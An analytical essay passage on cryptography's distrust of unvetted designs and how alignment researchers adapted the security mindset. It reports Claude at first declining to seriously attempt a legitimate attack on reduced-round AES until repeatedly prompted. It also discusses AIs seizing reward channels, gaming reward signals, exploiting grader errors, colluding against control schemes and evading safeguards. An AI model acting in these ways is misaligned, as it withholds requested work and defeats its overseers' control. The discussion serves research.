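The Open Smart Grid Protocol, a system for electricity meters, combined a well-known cipher with a very weak homemade "digest", a short tag computed with a secret key so that the receiver can tell whether anyone has altered a message. Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves, whose results Schneier reproduces, found that an attacker could recover the digest's key by asking for the tags of 13 messages. A better attack needed four messages and about 34 million (2²⁵) simple operations, which is trivial for a laptop. A third needed one genuine message and an average of 144 guesses,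 each of which the system would accept or reject. The protocol derived its encryption key from the digest's key, so these attacks let an intruder read messages as well as forge them.

### Publish, attack, then use

The usual remedy is to publish the whole design, let other people attack it, and use what survives. Publishing also helps attackers, but a design in a widely used product is unlikely to stay secret for long because people can work it out from the software. Keeping the design secret therefore mainly deters volunteers who would report the flaws they found.

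Schneier gives the example of IPSec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic. A committee designed it in public, and people spent years making proposals, breaking them and modifying them before publishing specifications in November 1998. This is the same cycle of breaking and fixing that his client went through, but with many attackers who used different methods and didn't stop after 40 hours.

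The procedure is for deciding which ciphers to rely on. People can still design and submit new ones, and the procedure would soon run out of designs to examine if they stopped. One commenter on the smart-grid affair, Scott Arciszewski, admitted that many people in the field had written homegrown cryptography they would never deploy. He thought the protocol's designers had erred by deploying unvetted code, not by writing it. Another commenter had used a weak cipher of his own to mark some scripts as not meant for the public. He knew anyone determined could read them, but nothing important depended on the cipher.

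Rejecting designs only when someone has demonstrated a break has a great advantage over using the crackpot checklists. It never rules out a sound design, because a design with a real break isn't sound. It can still lead people to give up on an idea that someone could have repaired. It also wrongly accepts flawed designs that nobody has broken yet, and a competition run by the US government provides an unusually good count of these.

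### Bernstein's count of failures

A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions. Most came from researchers in the field, so they were much better than the average homemade cipher.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein worked out how many of these designs had since failed. Bernstein, a cryptographer, co-designed one of the eventual winners and has long criticised NIST. He lists his verdicts on all the submissions, so readers can check them.

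He counts a design as broken if published work shows that attacking its smallest proposed version is easier than finding an AES-128 key by trying every possibility. NIST had required every submission to be at least that hard to break. AES is the standard US cipher, and AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

When it was unclear how much computation an attack required, Bernstein treated the design as unbroken. He considered only the original 2017 designs, so a broken design still counted as broken if it was later repaired. He didn't count software bugs against a design.

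| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Some of the failures were embarrassing. Lorenz Panny published a short program that decrypted messages from a submission called Guess Again without the key. With another submission, SRTPI, an attacker could prepare for a fraction of a second and then decrypt messages faster than their intended recipient. Other breaks were theoretical. Bernstein estimates that breaking a design called EMBLEM would take 2¹²¹ operations, which is below NIST's minimum but far more than anyone can carry out. He counts the attack as demonstrated for 20 of the 33 broken designs. None of the 33 breaks used a quantum attack, although the competition was held to find designs that resist quantum computers.

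The real failure rate could be higher than 48%, because some of the other 36 designs may have undiscovered flaws. But Bernstein judged each design by its smallest and weakest version, and larger versions of some may be fine. Either way, a design that specialists submit for a government standard has roughly an even chance of failing within six years, so Schneier's law applies to experts as well as amateurs.

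The first round of public attacks eliminated 21 of the 33 designs now known to be broken and none of the 36 still unbroken. This raised the share of unbroken designs among those remaining from 52% to 75%, a big improvement but still far too low for a bank to rely on.

NIST's own selection looks worse. It kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed and only 18 of the 36 that didn't. Only 10% of the 20 designs it dropped failed. Bernstein compares NIST to a blindfolded chimpanzee picking 28 of the 48 designs at random. He calculates that if every design had the same independent chance of failing, random selection would produce a result like NIST's less than 1% of the time.

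That figure partly reflects how unlikely any particular number of failures is. Given the 12 failures, 28 random picks would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time. Bernstein also warns that the failures weren't independent. A single line of attack broke four of NIST's choices because all four used the same kind of error-correcting code, and two others were closely related designs that were broken together. If each of these families counts as one design, NIST's 24 choices from 44 include 6 of the 8 failures, and random picking would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. These numbers are therefore poor evidence that NIST chose worse than chance, but they are also no evidence that it could tell which of the unbroken designs would last.

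Bernstein suggests two explanations for the pattern. NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be less secure, or researchers may have spent more time attacking the designs that NIST chose. If researchers later broke six of the 20 neglected designs and none of NIST's, the overall failure rate among the 48 would rise to 37.5%, slightly above the rate for NIST's selection.

### SIKE's ten good years

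SIKE was one of NIST's choices. It let two computers agree on a secret key, and its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between two elliptic curves. Schwabe (2025) points out in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC* that the underlying method had survived for a decade and that competent people had tried to break it. During the competition, SIKE's designers even reduced the size of its keys after a 2019 analysis of the computing resources the best known attacks would need.

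In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest current version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack. Improved attacks soon broke the largest keys in 11 seconds.

The new attack used a theorem from 1997 that earlier attackers hadn't thought to apply. Failed attacks are weaker evidence of a design's soundness when the attackers share blind spots. If ten teams would each break half of all unsound designs, surviving all ten multiplies a design's odds of being sound by 1,024 if the teams' failures are independent, but only doubles them if the teams share the same methods and blind spots. SIKE's record was evidence of soundness, but most of its attackers had learned the same techniques, so it was weaker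 evidence than the number of people and years suggested.

Other designs lose their security slowly. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) discusses ciphers based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2010 researchers proposed a lattice cipher in 256 dimensions that was supposed to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many papers have since reduced that figure a little at a time, and designers have moved to much larger lattices. Three more papers claimed small improvements to the attacks between October 2025 and February 2026. Bernstein asks whether today's dimensions will look as naive in 15 years as 256 does now.

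Schwabe belonged to the teams behind three of the new standards and openly describes their mistakes. An early security proof for Kyber, which became ML-KEM, applied to a slightly different cipher than the one the team submitted. Another team's original proof relied on finding a mathematical object that most likely didn't exist. A third design used a hash, a fingerprint of the message, that was too short for the claimed security level. These teams were large and experienced, and a lone designer would be unlikely to make fewer mistakes.

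### AI as an attacker

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes, and on May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it advanced nine candidates to a third round. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among them. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), had also worked on two of the existing standards, so HAWK's designers would easily have satisfied Brian Snow.

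On July 28 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

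Anthropic had told the designers in June. An outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition about 17 hours after it, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) adds that a separate team had attacked HAWK using different mathematics and help from GPT-5.6.

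The person who supervised Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Claude was also too quick to dismiss the task when a researcher asked it to attack a weakened form of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. At first it wouldn't seriously try, and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a thoroughly studied cipher. After repeated prompting it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Although AES's long history of failed attacks was a good reason to rely on it, that history didn't justify giving up on finding better attacks.

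These two attacks also differ in how easy they are to check. The HAWK attack runs on a real computer and produces a working key, so a sceptic can check it by running it. The AES attack would require about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

An untested attack can also be wrong. On July 31 Daniel Simon, known for his early work on quantum computing, circulated a draft of a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography in general. About two weeks later, according to the security company Keyfactor, three other researchers proved that his argument couldn't lead to an efficient solution.

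AI can examine obscure designs as well as famous ones. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate and test possible attacks before a human reviewed the evidence. Eight published constructions failed to do what their designers had claimed. One was a commitment scheme, a digital version of a sealed envelope, whose sender could open it to reveal any message. In each case, the failure came from what the designers had built on a hard problem, and the problem itself remained hard. Three other targets survived, though with narrower guarantees than a reader might have assumed.

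The most important standards have held up so far. On November 30, Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against their lowest security levels. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

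A cipher that survived years of human attacks before 2026 may have a weakness that an AI model could find in a weekend. Its record is still evidence of its security, but cryptographers now also need to know whether it has survived attacks by AI models.

### Good designs in bad code

Someone who follows Schneier's advice and picks a well-tested algorithm still needs software to run it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) examines 312 vulnerabilities reported between 2010 and 2020 in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call on. Only 27.2% were cryptographic, while 37.2% were memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored list. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, the cryptographic share was between 3.6% and 11.1%, depending on the scoring system.

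These figures depend on what counts as cryptographic. A later version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), attributed 27.5% of vulnerabilities to errors in cryptographic design and implementation, and a further 19.4% to side channels, which are leaks through things like how long a calculation takes. Counting both as cryptographic brings the share to nearly half. Memory problems caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities in libraries written in C and C++, programming languages that leave memory management to the programmer.

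Mistakes in applications are even more common. *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, an earlier study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, found only 17% in libraries, according to its 2014 abstract. The other 83% were in applications that misused the libraries, a mistake that can expose the key even when the cipher and library are good.

The maxim is too narrow if it means only "don't invent your own algorithm", because most of these failures happened to people who had obeyed it. Blessing and colleagues read it more broadly, as a warning that cryptographic code is complex and hard to secure, and their results support this. The most widely used library, OpenSSL, gained about one known vulnerability for every thousand lines of new code, and the median vulnerability remained exploitable for 4.18 years. If bugs last that long in some of the world's most closely watched code, a homemade library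 with no reported bugs has probably just been examined by fewer people.

But despite its title, the study can't show that homemade code is worse, because it doesn't include any. Some of its evidence even favours a careful kind of rolling your own. After a disastrous OpenSSL bug in 2014, Google made its own version, called BoringSSL, and deleted about 70% of the code, which avoided 24 of the 59 vulnerabilities later found in OpenSSL. This shows that the standard product can be more complicated than a particular user needs, but it doesn't suggest that beginners should write their own, since Google had professional cryptographers and started from existing code.

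### What the distrust costs

The best-known complaint against cryptography's gatekeepers is that they rejected Ralph Merkle. In 1974 Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, asked how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key if an eavesdropper heard everything they said, which nearly everyone assumed was impossible.

In his solution, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each of which takes about a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. Bob picks one at random, solves it and announces its serial number. Alice looks up the matching key, which they now share. The eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked and must solve half of them on average, which takes about 500 billion steps. With N puzzles of N steps each, Bob's work grows in proportion to N and the eavesdropper's in proportion to N².

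Merkle's professor didn't see the point of the project, and Merkle dropped the course. In 1975 he sent a paper to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal. An expert referee replied that it was outside the mainstream of cryptography and that sending information about keys in the open was extremely dangerous. The journal published the paper in 1978. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a much more practical method, which is now one of the foundations of internet security.

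The rejection was wrong, but the maxim doesn't justify it. Nobody was proposing to use Merkle's puzzles to protect real secrets. The journal had to decide whether to publish an idea so that other people could examine it, which public testing requires. The paper also challenged a standard assumption, and the referee responded by restating that assumption.

Merkle's scheme wasn't very good as a finished system, because an eavesdropper with enough computers could overcome the gap between N and N². It was valuable because it showed that something everyone thought impossible could be done. A reviewer who asked only whether the scheme was ready to use would have missed that. The practical harm was limited, because Diffie and Hellman saw the paper before publishing their own and cited it. Merkle's main loss was credit, and Hellman later argued that the Diffie-Hellman method should carry Merkle's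 name too.

Discouraged newcomers are harder to count. Arciszewski worried that mockery of the smart-grid protocol would teach young programmers never to write cryptography, when they ought to learn how people break it and then write something better. Another commenter, Martin Walsh, complained that reviewers have no time for anything unfamiliar unless someone pays them. He has a point, since Schneier says that amateur designs which survive a first look are usually not examined again.

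Newcomers are usually told to begin by breaking other people's designs. This is good advice, partly because it teaches the skill a designer needs, and partly because someone who recovers a secret key doesn't need a degree or a famous co-author to be believed. Newcomers with a new design have had no equally quick way to prove themselves, but AI may help them too. Most students can't afford a $100,000 AI attack on their own design, but the price will probably fall, and a designer can buy one without first persuading a busy expert that the design deserves attention. Surviving the attack wouldn't prove the design secure, but it would give an expert a much better reason to read it than the designer's own confidence.

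The distrust of new designs also concentrates trust in a few old ones. Schneier wrote in 1999 that the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket didn't apply to cryptography, where "there is security in following the crowd". But a crowd can be slow to adopt stronger designs. Critics said from the start that the 56-bit key of DES, the old US standard cipher, was too short. Its defenders denied that this mattered, which helped to delay stronger ciphers for decades. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days.

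Schneier's reason was that a system is only as strong as its weakest component. That is true when breaking any one component is enough to break the system, but designers can combine two ciphers so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 5% chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The cr.yp.to blog compares the older cipher in such a pair to a seatbelt. However, Ivezic notes that the added code may contain a bug that lets an attacker bypass both ciphers.

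Martin reports that after the lattice results in November, a panel of cryptographers also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm. If ML-KEM failed as suddenly as SIKE did, the older algorithm would still protect that traffic against today's computers.

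## How alignment researchers have used these precedents

Alignment researchers have borrowed more from cryptography than from patent law or physics. Much of the borrowing goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment. He wants researchers to have a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail instead of how it could work.

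In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from powerful AI, Yudkowsky grants that human scientists could overcome every difficulty he discusses if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He fears the "first critical try", when a failure would be fatal and researchers would still be using crude methods. He points out that for decades people built neural networks with a complicated function called a sigmoid, before discovering that a much simpler one worked better. Alignment researchers may have to succeed before they make discoveries like that. This is a reason for great caution, but it doesn't make alignment impossible in the way that perpetual motion is, or show in advance which proposals must fail.

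### "Show me what you've broken"

The fullest comparison with cryptography is in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. It quotes Schneier's law and describes a programmer who invents a trivially weak cipher and imagines an attacker looking at the scrambled message and giving up. According to the page, people make the same mistake when they propose to control powerful AIs by setting them against one another without asking how the AIs might cooperate.

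Its best example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence. AIXI chooses whatever actions will maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the channel and use it to train AIXI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel than by pleasing its makers. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would need unlimited computing power, but the flaw follows from the definition alone, so it counts as a break in the cryptographer's sense.

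Few alignment proposals are precise enough to break this way. If a proposal is vague, its author can always answer an objection by saying they meant something else, which is partly why the page recommends mathematical proposals. Vagueness also makes bad objections hard to refute, because nobody can show that an objection doesn't apply to a design that has barely been specified.

The page explains the difference between building a bridge and building a cipher with a metaphor from logic. An engineer needs a design d that stands up:

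there is a d such that d works

A cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack a that an opponent could think of:

there is a d such that, for every a, d survives a

A single good bridge is enough to settle the first question, but the second stays open however many attacks fail. Arbital puts alignment closer to the second because a powerful AI will search hard for ways to satisfy whatever criterion its makers gave it, earlier proposals haven't been complete solutions, and the first AI smarter than humans will be built without the long experience people have with bridges. The argument from earlier proposals resembles the French Academy's argument from seventy years of failed attempts to square the circle. It is evidence only that a new proposal is unlikely to be a complete solution.

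The page then applies Schneier's demand, "Show me what you've broken", to people who claim to be experts on AI safety. It says they should have a record of finding structural flaws in proposals, preferably flaws that others can verify. MIRI used to give new researchers a related exercise, in which they wrote a short program meant to do something useful, or destroy the world, on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do. A shorter companion page tells newcomers to look for demonstrable flaws in existing schemes before they try to solve the whole problem.

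A commenter on the companion page replied that modern cryptography doesn't work this way, except perhaps in the design of ciphers, and that it is "at best debatable" for alignment. With a cipher, "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result anyone can hope for, but the commenter thought people can say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. Someone else answered that breaking a widely used system brings great prestige throughout computer security.

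Both points are right. The designer of a protocol can often prove that anyone who breaks it could also solve a famous hard problem, and a reader can check the proof without asking which systems the designer has broken. But Naskrecki's AI agents broke eight constructions, which shows that this kind of work needs attackers too. Whether alignment researchers can say much more than "we couldn't break it" depends on what they can prove or measure about an AI, and the commenter's confidence doesn't settle that.

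A record of breaking things is worth looking for when hiring, but it matters much less once a proposal comes with a proof or an experiment. The Arbital page advises designers to submit safety schemes to outside experts, because people avoid looking at the flaws in their own ideas. That advice is useless if the experts will only read schemes from people who have already broken one.

### Ten parts at 30% each

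*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes an experiment on overconfidence. Three fairly young alignment researchers played a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, but had to plan the whole solution before making a move. Each got stuck, decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. Each did this three times, and all nine plans failed. If their percentages had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of all nine failing would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

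The sample is tiny, and the game's designers make its levels counterintuitive on purpose. A later group that included more experienced people did better, and one of them solved the level on the first try. Still, the exercise is good evidence that a planner's confidence can be a very poor guide to whether the plan will work, which is Schneier's point about ciphers.

One reader objected that the lesson applies in both directions. If people reason badly about unfamiliar things, they should distrust arguments for doom as much as plans for avoiding it. Another reader answered with "don't roll your own crypto". Cryptographers don't think a new system is as likely to work well as badly. They expect it to work badly, because it can fail in many ways and has to avoid all of them. If ten things must go right, and each has a 30% chance of going wrong, the chance of complete success is

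0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

The reader offered this as an illustration, and the arithmetic is correct if every part is necessary and the failures are independent. But other assumptions, which look just as reasonable, give completely different answers:

| Chance that each part fails | 3 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
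| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The number of parts is also partly a matter of taste. Someone who splits a part with a 30% chance of failure into two equal steps should give each step a chance of about 16%, which leaves the total unchanged. People are tempted to give each step 30% instead.

Yudkowsky has himself attacked calculations of this type. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his warning that anyone can drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. He criticised the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six things Donald Trump needed to win the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* reproduces the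 criticism and accepts that people can misuse the method. A sceptic about AI catastrophe could misuse it too, since an AI takeover scenario also has many steps.

Yudkowsky's first complaint, as Kaufman quotes it, is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance that a later part works should assume that all the earlier parts worked:

P(all work) = P(1 works) × P(2 works, given 1) × P(3 works, given 1 and 2) × …

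This matters whenever the parts share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the designers basically understand the AI, in which case each of the ten parts has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 55% chance. Averaged over the two cases, every part still has a 30% chance of failing. But the chance that all ten work is now

½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 30%

This is more than ten times the original answer. The first success is evidence that the designers understand what they are doing, and after nine successes the tenth part has about a 95% chance of working.

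Backups also help. If each of the ten parts has one independent backup, which also fails 30% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises from 2.8% to 39%. A second backup for each part raises it to 76%. If any one of ten independent safeguards is enough to prevent disaster, and each fails 30% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million.

Shared causes of failure make backups less reliable, though they made the chain more reliable. With the same 50% chance that the designers don't understand the AI, all ten safeguards fail together about once in 800 cases, roughly 200 times as often as before. If the AI were trying to get past the safeguards, joint failure would be even more likely, because an AI clever enough to defeat one would be more likely to defeat the others.

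The calculation is therefore a fair warning against relying on a plan, but 2.8% isn't an estimate of anything. Even if it were, it would be a poor reason not to read the plan. Only 0.5% of proposals were sound in the earlier invented example, so a plan with a 2.8% chance of complete success would be more than five times as promising as the average one. Assuming again, for simplicity, that a full reading gives the right answer, the plan would be worth reading if a sound plan was worth more than the effort of about 36 readings. A plan that failed would also have, on average, nearly seven working parts that somebody could use.

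### Is the AI an adversary?

Cryptographers presume a design will fail, because somebody is trying to break it. Arbital concedes that an AI won't be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'". It argues that an AI doesn't have to be hostile to find the flaws an attacker would look for.

The page illustrates this with Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. It could earn far more reward by building devices that show it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key, so that what looked like noise compresses to almost nothing. Such an AI is only looking for a high score, not trying to thwart anybody, but the highest scores come from strategies its designer never considered.

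The best-known criticism of the comparison is Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues that training an AI to have good values isn't like security, because no clever opponent is looking for holes in the training method. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks on a computer system, attackers will switch to the 1% that work, and the defence will soon stop almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to defeat the method on the next attempt. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

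How reassuring this is depends on what the 99% refers to. If it means that 99 out of 100 trained AIs come out well, a hundred independently trained AIs have only about a 37% chance of all coming out well. That may or may not be good enough, but nobody is searching for the bad case. If it means that an AI behaves well in 99% of situations, the risk depends on whether anyone steers it into the other 1%.

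Pope agrees that some people do. Users of ChatGPT deliberately wrote prompts that made it break its developer's rules, but ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations toward breaking them. Pope adds that humans aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly. He thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI avoids the circumstances in which its values would fail. This is a good point about what alignment requires, though Pope's evidence came from the chatbots of early 2023, which had few chances to choose their own circumstances.

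An AI that searches for high-scoring plans may not avoid its grader's errors. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, examines designs in which an AI looks for the plan that a grader will score highest. Suppose the AI considers a million plans, and the grader judges nearly all of them correctly but gives a perfect score to ten harmful ones. A plan chosen at random would almost never be one of the ten, but an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose one of them unless a good plan also gets a perfect score. Turner thinks such designs are doomed because nobody will make a grader without errors of this kind. He blames the designs, not alignment itself, and concludes that researchers should look for AIs that don't work this way.

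If Turner is right, the comparison with cryptography fits some alignment proposals much better than others. A critic has to read a proposal to find out whether it involves an AI searching against an imperfect grader.

Commenters on Pope's essay questioned him about the AI that training produces. One agreed that the training process isn't "thinking back" at anyone, but said that a misaligned AI would be. Pope, who had already accepted this in the essay, replied that a possible future adversary doesn't make today's research adversarial, and that the aim should be never to create one. The commenter shared that aim, as Yudkowsky does, but thought that most ways of training an AI would produce a misaligned one, and that avoiding those methods therefore requires a security mindset from the start. By the end they disagreed mainly about how many training methods would produce a misaligned AI, which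 an analogy can't settle.

Pope also thought the security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children with good values. The commenter, who lived with three small children, disagreed and recommended that he look into childproofing. Childproofing protects children from hazards in the house but doesn't give them values, as the commenter more or less admitted.

An earlier LessWrong post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, argued that once a system becomes vastly superintelligent, its developers must concentrate on security against adversarial forces. One respondent agreed only on the assumption of a discrete jump in abilities. If abilities grow gradually, the respondent argued, AIs may first cause failures that people survive, and these would show researchers where to look. This amounts to a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether researchers will be able to try again after a failure.

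Pope also lists ways machine learning differs from security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, join parts of different networks without retraining, or double a network's size without breaking it. Doing the equivalent to a cipher or a rocket would be disastrous. These facts show that machine learning has its own rules. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because they mostly concern how well a network performs a task, and a network can keep performing well while pursuing something its makers didn't intend.

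Pope's historical example is a stronger argument against confident dismissals. Learning theorists once had good theoretical reasons to think that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but they were wrong. Pope counts Yudkowsky among the doubters, citing a passage in which he mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from a network because it resembled the brain. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was rejecting only that inference, and in the same passage he did call reasoning by analogy one of the main sources of bad AI designs, a warning that applies equally to analogies with cryptography.

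Another LessWrong commenter accused alignment researchers of copying only half of the security tradition. In the commenter's experience, security researchers give credit for a flaw only after somebody has demonstrated it, ideally in a real product but at least in a toy program, while most supposed breaks of alignment proposals are just arguments. Others doubted that requiring a demonstration is the core of the security mindset, and pointed to toy models and historical examples that already show some of the problems. Waiting for a demonstration in a real product is also a bad policy if the failure would kill people. But it is reasonable to ask for a toy program, and an objection without one deserves less confidence than a working attack on a cipher.

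### The same few bad ideas

John Wentworth's September 2022 essay on newcomers' ideas relies much less on analogy. As mentioned earlier, Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose using AI to help align AI. They suggest having an AI interpret another AI's inner workings, find problems in another AI's plans, or help people design an aligned AI.

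Other newcomers, who know less about the standard arguments, suggest training AI on human feedback or repeating the process until the problems go away. Those who prefer theory tend to reinvent the method of having an AI work out what people want by watching what they do. Wentworth's first idea was of this kind.

He estimates that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He bases this on "very limited data" and warns at the start of the essay that it consists of subjective and tentative impressions, so neither the five years nor the 75% is a measurement.

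Wentworth thought people could learn much faster by attacking their own plans. He had taught about a dozen people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where they argued in groups and practised predicting what he or Yudkowsky would object to. He estimated that the programme had saved the typical participant about three years, because their project ideas now seemed to him about as good as those of people with three more years of experience. He had no comparison group, and students who have spent days learning to predict a teacher's objections will produce ideas the teacher likes better. Wentworth said he had designed the exercise to keep his views separate from theirs, and that participants still disagreed with him. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, suspected that having too many people imagine Yudkowsky's objections as they work had harmed alignment research overall.

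The essay doesn't explain why the common ideas are bad. When a reader asked, Raemon pointed to a separate series of posts in which Wentworth had given rough objections to a few of them. The 75% figure doesn't show that they are bad either, because a proposal may be obvious to most newcomers and still be right. One of the common ideas, using AI to align AI, has since become a major line of research.

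Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was the commenter mentioned earlier who called these ideas research topics and denied that they were bad. He agreed that nobody knew how to make any of them work, but thought they were all reasonable to pursue.

The difference between a topic and a solution matters when answering a newcomer. "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a respectable topic, but it isn't a solution until somebody explains how to train the first AI and why anyone should trust what it reports. The useful reply is to ask which part of the topic the newcomer wants to work on. One reader similarly described his own early ideas as topics, but gave Wentworth's exercise some of the credit for turning him away from them. So two people can agree that an idea is a topic and still disagree about whether the newcomer should keep pursuing it.

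Wentworth was generous toward newcomers. He wanted funders to pay for their training instead of their first ideas, and he gave his own students little direct criticism so that they wouldn't defer to him.

### From "not robust" to "not worth reading"

In the comments, a reader called moridinamael worried that researchers reject ideas that aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only ideas that are guaranteed to fail. Wentworth answered that a plan that isn't robust is guaranteed to fail in practice, because a new field always brings surprises and such a plan fails at the first one. He thought newcomers who are told "your plan fails in case X" often reply that X is unlikely, missing that X is only one example of a large class of possible failures.

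This is a strong argument against relying on a fragile plan. It is most convincing when the critic names the class, because "something unexpected might happen" applies to every plan.

Pope, in the same discussion, complained that the field dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making people smile. He thought this was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had explained clearly, step by step, why it was *bound* to fail. Wentworth replied that nobody in such a young field was going to prove such things either way, and that this hardly mattered for decisions. If an idea looks unlikely to work, he said, the best move in expected value is to "dismiss it and move on", perhaps leaving one or two people to look more closely.

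Here an argument against relying on a plan is used as a reason to ignore it. Wentworth was mostly talking about what to work on, which can take up years of a researcher's time, and his advice on that is reasonable. But spending an afternoon reading about an idea can be worthwhile even if the idea is too unlikely to justify a career. His exception for one or two people also works only if somebody takes the job, and each researcher can easily assume that somebody else has.

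Radford Neal, another commenter, also warned that a newcomer who hears from a mentor that an idea "won't work because of Y" may never notice that the argument about Y is wrong. He thought people question a dismissal more readily when they read it in a paper than when they hear it from somebody they admire. Wentworth agreed that newcomers should do such exercises with peers, not with someone whose judgement they would hesitate to question.

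Some alignment researchers treat whether an idea is worth reading and whether it is safe to rely on as separate questions. The *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, from June 2022, invited people to share ideas that weren't polished enough for their own posts. *Success without dignity* sketches how the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI, and warns at the outset that it lacks a security mindset and that readers will easily name ways its plans could fail. The world's safety shouldn't depend on such a sketch, but a critic can learn a good deal from seeing exactly how it would fail.

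### Borrowing Carroll's bar

In July 2022 a commenter on *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* proposed that alignment researchers borrow a filter from physics. The commenter quoted Sean Carroll's advice to ask anyone with a new theory of the universe what ratio of hydrogen to helium it predicts for the early universe, and then how much deuterium and lithium. The standard theory explains these quantities very well, so a rival without numerical predictions for them isn't worth taking seriously yet. The commenter suspected that alignment could have a similar list of questions, such as how a proposal deals with an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, or how the AI would correct itself in situations unlike its training.

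Someone replied that the field was too immature for this. They argued that researchers were groping in the dark and had not made even half of a safe AI, so half-baked suggestions for new directions were valuable.

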